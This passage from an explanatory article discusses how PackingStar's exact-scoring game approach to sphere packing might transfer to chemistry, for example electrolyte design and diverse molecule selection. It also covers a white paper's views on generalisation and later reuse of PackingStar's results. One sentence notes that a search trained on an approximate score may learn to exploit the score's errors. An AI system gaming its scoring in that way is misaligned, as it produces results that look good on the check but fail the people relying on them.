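The matrix game is much harder to transfer to chemistry, because it depends on an exact test of whether each new vector fits, and chemistry rarely has such a test. Suiren's developers, for example, built a library of 12,000 candidate molecules to train models that suggest new electrolytes for lithium batteries, but no short calculation can settle whether a new electrolyte will work well. A search that relies on an approximate score may also learn to exploit the score's errors. PackingStar avoids this problem because its rules are exact.

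The closest match in drug research is probably choosing a varied set of molecules to test. Chemists sometimes require any two molecules in the set to differ by at least a fixed amount, just as any two spheres must be at least 60 degrees apart. PackingStar's routine of filling a set, removing poor choices and refilling it could work there. But chemists seldom need the largest possible set, and simple methods already produce good sets, so the gain might be small.

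In the white paper, Xu, Cheng and their colleagues listed generalisation as an unsolved problem. They wrote that models are hard to adapt to new fields because they need a lot of training data and good scientific data are scarce. PackingStar got around the shortage by generating its own data through play, which works only where a computer can score every attempt with little computation. The researchers also wrote that AI still recombines existing knowledge and lacks real creativity, a more modest view than the one in version 3 of the PackingStar preprint.

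Other people have documented reuse only within the same branch of mathematics. Takhanov and Yun, and later the Qiushi Engine team, built on PackingStar's public arrangements and did not need the program or the platform.
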